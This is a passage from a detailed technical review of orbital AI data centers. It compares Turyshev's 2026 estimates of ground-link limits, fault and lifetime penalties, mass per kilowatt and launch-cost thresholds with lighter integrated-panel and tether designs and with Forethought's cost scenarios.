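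A relay moves the bottleneck to the constellation's links with the ground. Adding satellites increases the capacity between them, but ground gateways, radio spectrum and contact time still limit the traffic to Earth (*AI Infrastructure in Space*, 2026). In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) put Starlink's total capacity at about 100 Tb/s. This is plenty for a few large orbital data centers, but meeting the low projection of US demand growth would take 170,000 nodes, and each would get 0.6 Gb/s even if Starlink had no other customers.

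Turyshev also calculates the highest price a relay could charge before an operator's own ground network became the cheaper option. In his example, the operator's network costs $10,000 per kilowatt of IT power and carries 15 GB per kilowatt-hour, so the relay is cheaper only below about 0.95 cents per gigabyte. His June figures imply a much higher cost of $3.50 per gigabyte because the June station is slow and mostly idle. If the same $2 million a year paid for a 200 Gb/s station that many satellites kept busy for 12 hours a day, the cost would fall to about 0.7 cents per gigabyte.

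With gateway satellites, the computing satellites need only short-range lasers. If each of the four gateways in Turyshev's 20-node example averaged 26 Gb/s and the computers ran at 80% use, the group could exchange about 66,000 bits per joule with the ground. If every node had its own ground link, the limit would be five times higher, but the stations would have to serve 20 satellites instead of four. The satellites in a tightly packed group also pass out of a station's view together, so one gateway can't maintain the link after another moves out of view.

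Extra communications capacity adds fairly little mass to a satellite. Turyshev allows 5 to 80 kg for all the communications equipment on a 100 kW node, less than 2% of the node's roughly 5 t. Ground capacity is harder to expand, because every additional link needs a station in a suitable place and time on that station's schedule.

### Three kinds of work

Turyshev's three kinds of work differ in how much data has to cross the ground link.

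Space-native processing, which also includes controlling equipment in orbit, reduces traffic to the ground. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Axiom Space plans for observation satellites to send images over 2.5 Gb/s laser links to a nearby computing node, which would filter and compress them before sending the results to Earth. A camera that filled one of those links all day would produce more data than a 100 Gb/s link to a single ground station could carry in that time, based on the June figures. Keeping one image in 20 would cut the flow to 0.125 Gb/s, which the ground link could easily carry.

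Typical tasks for edge computing on a communications constellation are storing popular files close to users, planning traffic routes and detecting network attacks. Much of the data passes through these satellites anyway, and a stored file has to be uploaded only once to serve many people. Turyshev considers the arrangement favorable as long as the computing doesn't require more link time or gateways.

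General computing for users on Earth requires sending new inputs up and results back down. Turyshev lists only a few suitable jobs: large sets of random trials or parameter tests, offline rendering and video encoding, and some big simulations. They all involve a lot of computing on little data and can wait for a link. Whether any of the three kinds of work is profitable is a separate question that depends on mass, lifetime and launch price.

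### Which jobs fit through the link

The table compares several jobs with the limits Turyshev calculates for a node with one 200 Gb/s terminal, four ground stations and 80% use. The job figures are illustrative, and the paragraphs below give the assumptions behind them.

| Job or limit | Bits per joule | GB per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text loaded in advance | 77 | 0.03 |
| Text inference | 3,500 | 1.6 |
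| Mixed inference, from Bargatin and colleagues | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| **Limit for a 1 MW node** | 32,800 | 14.8 |
| **Limit for a 100 kW node** | 328,000 | 148 |
| Server reading files stored on Earth | 1,000,000 | 450 |

The training example assumes 15 trillion tokens, the short word fragments that language models process. At four bytes each, they take up 60 TB. A 1 MW cluster training on them for 90 days would transfer very little data relative to the computing it does, even if the operator also sent some saved copies of the model to Earth.

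But the data has to go up first, and the record laser speeds are for sending data down. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists uplinks of 10 Gb/s or less for current commercial systems, while two NASA projects aim for 100 Gb/s or more. With Turyshev's four-station fractions, a 10 Gb/s uplink would average 1.3 Gb/s and take about four days to load the 60 TB. A 10 PB video collection would take almost two years. Turyshev therefore sets separate limits for each direction and warns that loading the data can determine whether a training job is practical.

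Sun and colleagues conclude that the ground link is the main bottleneck for orbital data centers, partly because data flows inside a data center on Earth are far larger and can reach a million gigabits per second. This comparison overstates the problem, because most of those flows are between servers and would stay in orbit. But better ground stations wouldn't speed up large training runs, which are limited by how slowly satellites exchange data with each other compared with racks in a building. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, estimates with a deliberately crude model that 8,000 satellites joined by 100 Gb/s lasers would train a large model 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than an equivalent center on the ground.

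Text inference (running a trained model to answer written requests) requires very little data transfer if the model is already in orbit. If a 100 kW node produces a million tokens a second, it uses 0.1 joules per token, and at 32 bits per token its answers need only 32 Mb/s. Adding ten tokens of prompt for each token of answer brings the total to about 3,500 bits per joule, roughly 1% of the node's limit. Less efficient chips would use more energy per token and so transfer even less data per joule. Even at $3,500 per terabyte, transmitting a million tokens of text would cost about 1.4 cents.

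The node also needs a copy of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than two hours to upload at 1.3 Gb/s.

Images, sound and video use more of the link. Bargatin and colleagues expect inference that includes screen sharing, audio and video to need about 0.02 Tb/s for every 2 MW, which is still below both limits. Their upper estimate for a 20 MW center is 10 to 20 Tb/s, which is 50 to 100 times more data per joule and would exceed both limits.

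Services that depend on large stores of data on Earth can easily exceed the limits too. Suppose a server uses 1 kW and reads files from the ground at 1 Gb/s, which is an ordinary speed inside a data center. It needs three times the data rate that the 100 kW node can supply per kilowatt, and 30 times what the 1 MW node can. Copying the files to orbit would solve this only if they rarely changed.

Interactive services also need a link that is always available, and an average data rate doesn't measure availability. With Turyshev's 20% visibility, a satellite that relied on its own ground stations would be out of contact 80% of the time. Even with ample average capacity, a chatbot would need a relay so that users didn't have to wait for the next pass.

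The remaining delay is small for a conversation. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* puts the round trip at about 5 ms for users directly below the orbit and 80 ms through a low-orbit relay for those 10,000 km away. A relay in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, takes about 520 ms. Delay matters more for AI agents that write software, because they may have to wait for each step's result before starting the next. If an agent's files and tools were on Earth and it made 200 requests to them in a row, the low-orbit relay would add 16 seconds and the geostationary one 104 seconds. Keeping the files and tools in orbit next to the model would remove most of that delay.

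## April 2026: lifetime, launch price and the cost test

Turyshev calculates the limits on mass and data links as if every satellite worked perfectly until retirement. In the rest of the April paper, he estimates how much computing an operator loses to radiation, breakdowns and age. He then tests whether an orbital data center could match the cost of one on the ground.

### Interruptions and radiation damage

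A single energetic particle can flip a bit in memory or force a processor to restart. The hardware recovers, but a long job may have to go back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. Turyshev estimates the share of computing time that remains useful:

useful share = 1 − s/i − n × (r + i/2)

Here s is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, i is the interval between checkpoints, n is the fault rate, and r is the recovery time after each fault. The formula includes i/2 because a fault occurs, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, and the computers must repeat all the work done since the last checkpoint.

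Turyshev does not specify a fault rate. A node that spends a minute saving its progress every hour and has one fault a day, with a five-minute recovery, would lose about 4% of its time. With one fault an hour, it would lose more than a quarter, even if it saved every 11 minutes, the best interval under the formula. The rate is probably much lower, at least for memory. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, or between one and 14 a year for a node with 140 chips.

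Radiation also does lasting damage, which depends on the total dose. Behind a few millimeters of aluminum, Turyshev expects about 5 krad over five years in a 600 km dawn-dusk orbit and 12 to 20 krad at 1,200 km. He takes these order-of-magnitude values from published cases for similar orbits. Google's chips withstood up to 15 krad, according to Forethought. That leaves a comfortable margin in the lower orbit, but an operator who moved higher to avoid the seasonal eclipses would lose most or all of it.

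### The lifetime penalty

Other failures put a whole node out of service for good. The cause may be radiation, debris, a broken thruster or a bad software command. Turyshev adds all of these into one yearly loss rate, λ. If the rate is constant, a fraction e^(−λt) of the nodes still works after t years. Averaging this over a mission of T years gives the share of the planned computing that the nodes deliver:

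delivered share = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The operator pays for every satellite in full but gets only this share of the computing, so the cost of each unit rises by the inverse, which is the lifetime penalty:

lifetime penalty = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

In Turyshev's main case, the loss rate is 10% a year and the mission lasts five years, so λT is 0.5. About 61% of the nodes survive to the end, and the average node delivers 3.9 years of computing instead of five. The penalty is 1.27, so each unit of computing costs 27% more than if no nodes failed. At a 20% annual loss rate, the penalty is 1.58.

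The penalty only measures how far a mission falls short of its planned length, so a higher penalty doesn't always mean more expensive computing. A ten-year mission with a 10% loss rate also has a penalty of 1.58, but its average satellite delivers 6.3 years of computing, so each year costs less.

Turyshev uses the 10% as an illustration and doesn't derive it from flight records. Debris probably accounts for little of it. Forethought counts no confirmed debris losses in roughly 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation, so debris probably destroys no more than about one in 9,000 satellites of that kind a year. A 100 kW node would take more hits because it has over 800 m² of array and radiator, but debris would have to destroy it about 900 times as often as that to reach 10% a year.

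Individual chips also fail inside nodes that otherwise work. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on Meta's record on the ground, so 38% have failed after five years. It therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. The increase should be only about 25% by Turyshev's formula, because most of the chips that fail work for part of the mission. If an operator lost 10% of its nodes and 9% of its remaining chips each year, the penalty would be 1.56.

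Turyshev makes two further adjustments. To account for the wait for a replacement, he multiplies the cost by 1 + λ × delay, so a six-month wait adds 5% at a 10% loss rate. To account for events that disable many nodes together, such as a faulty software update, he multiplies the yearly chance of the event by the share of capacity it removes and adds the result to the loss rate. An update that destroyed half a cluster once in 20 years would raise the rate from 10% to 12.5% and the penalty from 1.27 to 1.34.

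#### Aging chips

A working node can also lose value as newer chips do more work for the same power. Turyshev treats this as a second yearly loss and adds it to the first. If the best chips on the ground improve by 20% a year, the combined rate is 30% and the penalty over five years is 1.93, so the average node delivers only 2.6 years' worth of up-to-date computing. If performance per watt doubled every two years, the penalty would be 2.5.

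This overstates orbit's disadvantage relative to Earth, because a ground operator who keeps its chips for five years falls behind in the same way. But the ground operator can put new chips in the same building and use the same power supply, while in orbit the solar array and radiators retire with the old chips unless someone can replace the chips in space. Turyshev keeps 1.27 as his main penalty and recommends adding obsolescence for specific projects, especially those that rely on AI chips.

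### The cost condition

For an orbital data center to compete, the cost of building and launching it, plus its data links and operations, must not exceed the cost of equivalent infrastructure on Earth. Turyshev writes this per kilowatt of IT power:

(L + B) × m + link + operations ≤ E

If links and operations cost nothing, the price of launching a kilogram of satellite (L) plus the price of building it (B) can be at most E/m, where E is the cost on Earth and m is the mass per kilowatt.

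Turyshev puts E at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt and works the example at 40 kg/kW, toward the light end of his range of 34 to 59. Dividing E by that mass gives an allowance of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and construction together. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,360 per kilogram, or 3.4 to 13.5 times the allowance. His more detailed 20-node cluster weighs about 49 kg/kW, which would cut the allowance to between $204 and $816 per kilogram.

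Links and operations reduce the allowance further. At 40 kg/kW, every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on them lowers it by $25 per kilogram. Turyshev assumes that an optical ground station costs $5 million to $50 million. Four stations at the lowest price would cost a 2 MW cluster $10,000 per kilowatt, which equals the entire lowest benchmark. If 20 MW of satellites shared those stations, they would cost $1,000 per kilowatt, so a small cluster needs either a shared ground network or a cheap relay.

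The test is a necessary condition. A design could pass and still lose money, because the short form of the test ignores failures and idle time. If a design fails, it costs more than its equivalent on Earth for the chosen inputs, but the satellites could still work, and lighter hardware or cheaper launches would change the result. The benchmark also has little relevance to customers who can't get power on the ground at any price, or who would pay extra for computers that nobody can physically reach.

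### What the Earth benchmark includes

The $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt that Universe Today gives as the cost of a high-end AI data center does not include the chips. Turyshev's benchmark covers the building, the cooling and the electrical equipment, which in some cases includes a substation or transmission line. He leaves chips and servers out of both the orbital and ground costs because he assumes the operator would buy much the same ones for either location.

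Turyshev is less clear about whether the cost on Earth includes electricity. He lists it as part of that cost in one passage, but elsewhere he explains that the price of energy does not affect this test and enters only a separate comparison of yearly costs. The second reading fits his sources, which are guides to construction costs, so the $10,000 to $40,000 is the price of an empty data center, excluding electricity.

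The upper half of his range looks high for North America. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield puts new data centers in the US and Canada at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt without chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. At 40 kg/kW, that would allow $223 to $583 per kilogram.

SpaceX may build ground data centers for much less. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an early draft of the company's prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at its Colossus II data center. That is too low to include chips, and it would leave an orbital competitor only $68 per kilogram. SpaceX removed the figure from the later version, so it is weak evidence for what others would pay.

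#### Whether the comparison is fair

The test compares the price of a building with the price of a satellite, although the building lasts much longer. Forethought spreads the cost of ground facilities over 20 years and the cost of satellites over five. Doing the same here lowers the allowance. Including electricity raises it, because the ground operator pays for electricity every year and the satellite operator doesn't.

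Leaving the chips out of the cost test favors orbit if whole nodes fail, because a node's chips are lost with it. Forethought prices chips and servers at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, or $25,600 per kilowatt, which is more than most ground facilities cost. With a lifetime penalty of 1.27, including them adds about $6,900 per kilowatt to the cost of orbit.

The table applies these corrections in turn, and each row includes the corrections above it. Only the top row comes from Turyshev. The other rows assume an interest rate of 8%, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 20% extra power for cooling on the ground.

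| Allowance for launch and construction, per kg | Earth at $10,000/kW | Earth at $20,000/kW | Earth at $40,000/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turyshev's test at 40 kg/kW | $250 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Building lasts 20 years, satellite five | $102 | $203 | $407 |
| Ground operator pays for electricity | $186 | $287 | $491 |
| 10% of nodes fail each year | $146 | $226 | $386 |
| Failed nodes take their chips with them | $10 | $90 | $250 |

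Turyshev's short test is, on balance, lenient toward orbital data centers. The last row depends heavily on the 10% annual loss rate, for which there is little evidence. At 2% a year, its values would be $146, $242 and $436. An operator with expensive chips could gain as much from more reliable satellites as from a large cut in launch prices.

Forethought's totals support the table's middle values. Its three scenarios for Earth cost $11,200 to $16,900 per kilowatt over five years, including energy but not chips. Dividing by 40 kg/kW gives $280 to $420 per kilogram, before accounting for any failures.

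### Launch prices today

Turyshev gets $3,360 per kilogram by dividing SpaceX's price of $74 million by the 22,000 kg a Falcon 9 can lift to low orbit. But SpaceX's 2024 *Capabilities & Services* gives 22,000 kg as the limit for a fully expendable rocket. The listed price covers only 5,500 kg to the high transfer orbit used for geostationary satellites, although an expendable Falcon 9 can take 8,300 kg there. So the price seems to be for a launch in which SpaceX recovers the booster, which can lift less because it has to keep some fuel for landing.

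An investor quoted by Asianet Newsable assumes that a reusable Falcon 9 carries 17 t, which would raise the price to about $4,350 per kilogram. That price also assumes a full rocket. Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* notes that the customer on a dedicated flight pays for the entire launch, even if the cargo doesn't use all the capacity. Three of Turyshev's 4.9 t nodes would fit within 17 t but a fourth would not, so the price would be about $5,000 per kilogram.

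SpaceX doesn't have to pay its own list price, and the same investor estimates that a Falcon 9 launch costs the company around $1,000 per kilogram. Even that would use up Turyshev's highest allowance and leave nothing for building the satellite.

The plans depend instead on Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, which the company wants to make fully reusable. SpaceX states in its prospectus that AI satellites at scale need full reuse to make economic sense, according to The Space Review. The company has not yet achieved full reuse. On Starship's 15th test flight in November 2026, the upper stage returned to the launch tower for the first time, but the booster aborted its catch and exploded before reaching the water, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026).

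### When construction becomes the limit

Forethought estimates what a Starship launch would cost SpaceX at different levels of reuse. Subtracting those costs from Turyshev's allowances gives the amount left for construction at 40 kg/kW.

| Launch | Cost per kg | Left at $10,000/kW | Left at $20,000/kW | Left at $40,000/kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 at list price | $3,360 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
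| Starship, no reuse | $475 | nothing | $25 | $525 |
| Starship, booster flies 10 times | $228 | $22 | $272 | $772 |
| Starship, both stages fly 10 times | $93 | $157 | $407 | $907 |
| Starship, both stages fly 25 times | $51 | $199 | $449 | $949 |
| Starship, both stages fly 100 times | $19 | $231 | $481 | $981 |

Most of the benefit comes from reusing both stages about ten times. Going from 10 flights to 100 would add only $74 per kilogram to that benefit. Even free launches couldn't raise the construction budget above $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, or $1 million to $4 million for a 4 t node without its chips.

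Traditional satellites cost far more than this. Thunder Said Energy, an energy research firm, puts the cost of a 2 t GPS satellite at $250 million, or $125,000 per kilogram. Mass production lowers the cost greatly. TMF Associates infers from SpaceX's prospectus that each new Starlink V3 satellite costs about $2 million. A Starship can carry 60 of them, so if its capacity is 100 to 150 t, each weighs at most 1.7 to 2.5 t and costs at least $800 to $1,200 per kilogram to build.

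For satellites made at that price, construction costs more than launch once launch falls below roughly $1,000 per kilogram. At $1,000 per kilogram for construction and $51 for launch, a 40 kg/kW data center would cost about $42,000 per kilowatt, just over Turyshev's highest benchmark. Computing satellites might cost less per kilogram than Starlink satellites, because most of their mass is solar arrays and radiators, while Starlink satellites carry a lot of communications equipment. But they would have to be several times cheaper to meet the lower benchmarks.

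The same problem affects an estimate by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. According to Mint's *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers*, the firm prices a 1 GW orbital data center at $170 billion, including about $100 billion for launch and satellites, and estimates that it would cost three times as much as one on Earth. The firm concludes that launch costs must fall by 70% to make orbit competitive. Even if launch made up the entire $100 billion, a 70% cut would only reduce the total to $100 billion, compared with about $57 billion on the ground. Cheaper satellites or savings on running costs would have to close the remaining gap.

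Reducing a satellite's mass per kilowatt lowers both launch and construction costs. SpaceX's target of less than 10 kg/kW would raise the allowance to at least $1,000 to $4,000 per kilogram. If construction cost $1,000 per kilogram and launch cost $93, the data center would cost about $11,000 per kilowatt, near the bottom of Turyshev's benchmark. SpaceX and Turyshev therefore disagree more about how much a working satellite has to weigh than about launch prices.

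### The verdict on each kind of work

Turyshev concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible but that most would not be competitive substitutes for data centers on Earth. His conclusion depends on what the computers are used for.

Turyshev considers space-native processing the strongest early use because it reduces traffic on the ground link. The computers also need only add more value to the mission than the same mass and power would in another use, such as a better camera, and don't have to compete on cost with a data center on Earth.

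Turyshev also considers edge computing on a communications constellation promising, because the computers have to cover only the costs they add. The mass saving is limited, however, because the array and radiators alone come to 29.4 kg/kW in his base case. Even if the rest of the satellite were free, the allowance would rise only to between $340 and $1,360 per kilogram. The larger saving is on the communications link, which could otherwise cost $10,000 per kilowatt or more.

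General computing for users on Earth has neither advantage. Turyshev finds it credible only if the satellites are light, last a long time and stay busy, the jobs exchange little data with the ground, and launch and construction are both very cheap. He requires all of these at once. A cheap launch doesn't make up for an idle satellite, for example, and a job that needs more data than the link can carry won't run however efficient the satellite is. If the combined cost of launch and construction stays well above his range of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, he expects general computing to fail the test even if the power system works perfectly.

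### What would validate the model

Turyshev's model combines many details into a few averages, and he lists the work needed to replace them. A real project would need a parts list in place of his estimated fixed mass, and a reliability budget in place of a single loss rate. He wants radiation simulations of the chosen orbit that include solar storms and the shielding of the actual satellite. They should also follow the Sun's activity cycle, because an active Sun expands the upper atmosphere and increases the drag on satellites in low orbits.

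The radiators need the most detailed checks. His formula gives each panel one temperature and one average level of absorbed heat. Engineers would have to calculate how the temperature varies across a panel and what happens when a shadow passes over it. They would also have to show that the coolant flows steadily, that a punctured section can be shut off, and that the panels survive unfolding. Any of these could change the radiator's temperature or its weight per square meter, two of the inputs that most affect total mass.

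For the data link, Turyshev wants actual relay prices, guarantees of service and access to gateways, along with weather records for the ground stations. A company could do most of this analysis before launch. The yearly loss rate is harder to establish this way because it depends on how well large computing satellites hold up over several years in orbit.

Turyshev also asks anyone assessing an orbital data center to publish its mass per kilowatt, sustained data rate, expected computer use, lifetime penalty, number of spares and required launch-plus-build cost.

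## Spring and summer 2026: other engineering estimates compared

Other published estimates of how much an orbital data center would weigh per kilowatt fall into two groups. Those based on existing satellites and solar arrays come to about 35 to 44 kg/kW, within Turyshev's range of 34 to 59. Those based on new, purpose-built hardware come to 5 to 10 kg/kW, in line with SpaceX's target of more than 100 kW of computing per metric ton. Cost estimates can differ even when the weight estimates are similar.

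### One panel for power, computing and cooling

In April 2026, the month Turyshev submitted his first paper, three researchers at the University of Austin proposed a much lighter satellite. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) claim 112.5 kW of computing per metric ton, or 8.9 kg/kW. They don't cite Turyshev, but their design is a direct alternative to the spacecraft he assumes.

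Most designs have separate solar wings, a central box of computers and a radiator, with cables and coolant pipes between them. Gaalema and colleagues combine all three in each panel, which is 1.7 m square and about 6 mm thick. The panel has thin solar cells on the front, then an insulating gap, a small module of chips, and a radiator on the back.

The radiator is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed container with a little water at low pressure. Water evaporates next to the chips, the vapor spreads across the panel and condenses in cooler areas, and a mesh draws the liquid back without pumps. Each panel supplies 1 kW to its own chips, so no heat or large current has to travel along the satellite.

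About 16,000 panels form a strip 20 m wide and 2.2 km long that weighs 150 t and supplies 16 MW. The strip launches rolled around a hub inside one Starship, and argon gas inflates tubes along its edges to unroll it. Copper links between neighboring panels let four of them work as one server. Gaalema and colleagues intend the satellite for inference because training requires the chips to be more closely synchronized. They calculate that 512 panels could run a large model for 256 sessions at once, at 2 kW per session.

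### Where the weight goes

The paper's figures for panel area, output and overhead give about 105 kW per metric ton (9.5 kg/kW), slightly below its headline result. The table divides that mass into Turyshev's categories.

| Part of the satellite | Turyshev | Integrated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 16.9 kg/kW | 1.5 kg/kW |
| Radiator | 12.5 kg/kW | 6.9 kg/kW |
| Everything else | 5 to 30 kg/kW | 1.1 kg/kW |
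| Total | 34 to 59 kg/kW | 9.5 kg/kW |

#### Solar arrays

Turyshev assumes that an array produces 100 W/kg. Gaalema and colleagues give 506 W/kg for their solar layer, and the masses they list imply nearly 700. Both of their figures exclude the frame, because the radiator supports the cells and is counted separately. The whole panel, including its radiator and chips, would produce 115 W/kg, slightly more than Turyshev assumes for an array alone.

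The solar cells would be perovskite, a cheap light-absorbing crystal, on very thin silicon. Gaalema and colleagues expect 27% efficiency at 70 °C, but the cells still have to pass radiation tests for a roughly five-year mission.

The University of Pennsylvania design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* is lighter still. Thousands of small nodes hang along a kilometers-long tether. Gravity keeps the tether taut, so the structure needs no stiff frame. Each node has two discs of solar film that together weigh 2 kg and produce 2 kW. That is 1 kW/kg, ten times Turyshev's specific power. The whole node weighs 10 kg, or 5 kg/kW.

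That total seems too low for the node's parts. The solar discs and a 5 kg radiator leave 3 kg for the chips, the tether and a 20 mm thick shield of water and aluminum. Even if the shield were all water, 3 kg would cover only a cube about 16 cm on a side, leaving no mass for the chips inside. The laser routers and the spacecraft at each end of the tether add more mass. The 5 kg/kW figure is best treated as a lower limit for this kind of design.

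#### Radiators

Turyshev's radiator runs at 77 °C, and the integrated panel's at 35 °C. By Turyshev's formula, a 35 °C radiator would need 5.2 m² of surface and weigh 26 kg per kilowatt of computing. Gaalema and colleagues' figures are 2.9 m² and 6.9 kg.

About half of this difference comes from area. They allow 4% extra power for the rest of the satellite, compared with Turyshev's 25%, and assume the back of the panel has a clear view of space. They also allow for 92 W/m² of unwanted heat (80 leaking through from the solar cells and 12 from Earth), compared with Turyshev's 150 W/m². The other half comes from the radiator's weight, which is 2.4 kg/m² in their design and 5 kg/m² in his.

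Forethought also expects lighter radiators than Turyshev does. Its conservative design is a carbon-fiber panel at 20 °C that sheds 175 W/kg, or 5.7 kg per kilowatt of heat. Turyshev's weighs 10 kg per kilowatt, although it is much hotter. Forethought counts both faces of the panel and gives them a white coating that absorbs only 9% of sunlight. If Turyshev's 5 kg/m² also described a panel that radiates from both faces, the mass of his radiators would fall from 12.5 to about 6.3 kg/kW. Forethought notes that nobody has deployed radiators this light at the scale a data center would need.

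In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev lists the radiation law among the limits that better operations cannot remove. The same law applies to the lighter designs, whose advantage depends on how much a square meter of radiator weighs and how much of it faces clear space. Engineers can test both.

#### Chip temperature

The vapor chamber keeps the chips at about 41 °C, only 5 to 7 °C warmer than the radiator. Cooler chips leak less current and can run at a lower voltage. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a chip would use 0.204 joules per token at 41 °C, compared with 0.274 at 105 °C, the highest temperature most of these chips allow. The cool panel would therefore produce about a third more tokens with the same power.

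Mass per kilowatt doesn't capture this benefit. If the chips ran 25 °C hotter than Turyshev's 77 °C radiator, they would be close to 105 °C, so the gap in mass per unit of computing could be up to a third wider than the gap in mass per kilowatt. But this estimate extrapolates from a single published operating point for Nvidia's Rubin chip. The advantage over normal liquid cooling on the ground is only about 4%.

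#### Aging, darkness and radiation

The integrated panel's mass per kilowatt, unlike Turyshev's, doesn't include a margin for aging. If its cells lost 15% of their output, as Turyshev assumes for his, the satellite would need more panels and its mass would rise from 9.5 to about 11 kg/kW. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells age much faster, losing 8% of their output a year and a third over five years.

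Gaalema and colleagues also leave out batteries because they expect continuous sunlight at 1,000 km. However, a dawn-dusk orbit avoids Earth's shadow all year only above about 1,400 km. At 1,000 km, the satellite would spend up to 13 minutes of each orbit in darkness for about eight weeks a year. Batteries to keep the computers running through the darkness would add about 2.4 kg/kW, based on the battery figures in Turyshev's August paper. The operator could instead switch the computers off, but that would interrupt its customers. The Penn design avoids the problem by flying at 1,600 km.

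Higher orbits have more radiation. Behind 10 mm of aluminum, Forethought expects 1 to 2 krad a year at 800 km, about ten times the dose at 550 km. Google's Suncatcher paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), reports that the memory on the company's chips began to behave irregularly at 2 krad, although the processors kept working up to 15 krad. The memory on a similar chip at 1,000 km might therefore develop problems within a year or two.

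The integrated panel has much less shielding than that. It has 3 mm of polyethylene over the front of the chips, which Gaalema and colleagues say may be marginal. Putting 10 mm of aluminum on both sides of each chip module would add less than 1 kg/kW. The added thickness would be a harder problem than the mass, because the module would become several times thicker than the panel, which has to roll up tightly to fit in the rocket.

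Google expects a radiation dose of 0.75 krad over five years behind 10 mm of aluminum, compared with Turyshev's 5 krad behind thinner shielding in a similar orbit. At Turyshev's dose rate, the memory would reach 2 krad after about two years.

#### Structure

The integrated design has very little structure. Its flexible supports and inflated stiffener weigh 0.15 kg/m², or about 7 t for a strip 2.2 km long, and its hub, engines, controls and radios weigh about another 7 t. Turyshev allows 2 to 6 t for the structure of a single 1 MW satellite, which has one-sixteenth of the power.

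Gaalema and colleagues have not yet analyzed how the strip would bend and twist, and they call twisting their most important structural risk. Gravity would help keep the strip vertical, but it might still need thrusters or adjustable gas pressure to stay flat. By the rule in Turyshev's August paper, a 1,100 m wing would sway about 120 times more slowly than a 100 m wing of the same construction.

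The design tolerates punctures well, however, because each panel has its own cooling. Suppose small particles pierced the panels 100 times as often per square meter as in the earlier example of a radiator with a 95% chance of surviving intact. The satellite would lose about 900 panels over its mission, or 6% of its computing power.

Accounting for aging, batteries and the smallest fixed mass Turyshev allows would bring the integrated design to about 17 kg/kW, nearly twice the published figure but half of Turyshev's lowest total. Most of the remaining difference depends on whether a light radiator can also serve as the frame of a solar array, which nobody has shown in orbit at this size. *AI Infrastructure in Space*, a review from August 2026, calls for simulations, ground testbeds and trials in orbit to answer such questions.

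### The integrated panel in Turyshev's cost test

Under Turyshev's test, an operator could spend $1,050 to $4,200 per kilogram on launch and construction combined at 9.5 kg/kW, or $590 to $2,350 at 17 kg/kW. Turyshev calculates a lower range, $250 to $1,000, for a 40 kg/kW satellite.

Launch would be a small part of the cost. Forethought estimates that launch would cost $93 per kilogram if SpaceX reused both stages of Starship ten times, which is less than $900 per kilowatt at 9.5 kg/kW. Even without reuse, launch would cost about $4,500 per kilowatt.

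The solar cells could cost much more. Gaalema and colleagues give a very rough future price of $5 to $15 per watt for their chosen type of cell, or $5,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt. That is between half and one and a half times Turyshev's lowest benchmark of $10,000 per kilowatt. Forethought assumes only $0.75 per watt for silicon arrays like those on Starlink satellites, which are several times heavier.

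A lighter satellite can therefore fail the cost test if it is expensive enough per kilogram. Gaalema and colleagues consider the prices of cells, chips, radiators and launches too uncertain for a comparison of cost per computation.

### Similar weight, different cost

Forethought's mass estimates are much closer to Turyshev's. In its conservative scenario, radiators weigh 5.7 kg/kW and make up about 13% of the system's mass, which implies a total of about 44 kg/kW. The same calculation gives about 35 kg/kW for its median scenario. But Forethought concludes that orbital data centers could become competitive within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track.

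It adds up the cost of 1 GW of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion for chips and servers in every case.

| Scenario | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, solar power with batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
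| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The median orbital scenario costs $9,400 per kilowatt without chips and servers. Forethought includes 38% extra in this figure to make up for failed chips, so the original satellite costs about $6,800. Launching 35 kg at $100 per kilogram takes $3,500 of that, leaving $3,300 for construction, or about $95 per kilogram.

Starlink V3 satellites appear to cost at least $800 to $1,200 per kilogram to build. Forethought's estimate is much lower, partly because it assumes solar arrays made from cheap commercial cells, at about $70 per kilogram. At $95 per kilogram for construction and $100 for launch, a 35 kg/kW satellite costs $6,800 per kilowatt and meets Turyshev's strictest benchmark. Raising construction to $800 per kilogram brings the total to $31,500 per kilowatt, which meets only his most generous benchmark. Forethought and Turyshev differ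 mainly over how cheaply a company can mass-produce satellites.

Forethought is more cautious about timing. It doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. US regulators currently allow Starship 145 launches a year, which Forethought estimates could carry about 0.5 GW of computing a year. Meeting even the low projection of US demand growth, 17 GW, would take 34 years at that rate.

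### Why the launch-price thresholds differ

Studies variously estimate that orbital data centers start to make sense when launch prices fall to $100, $200, $250 or $400 per kilogram. Some of these thresholds account for only part of the cost.

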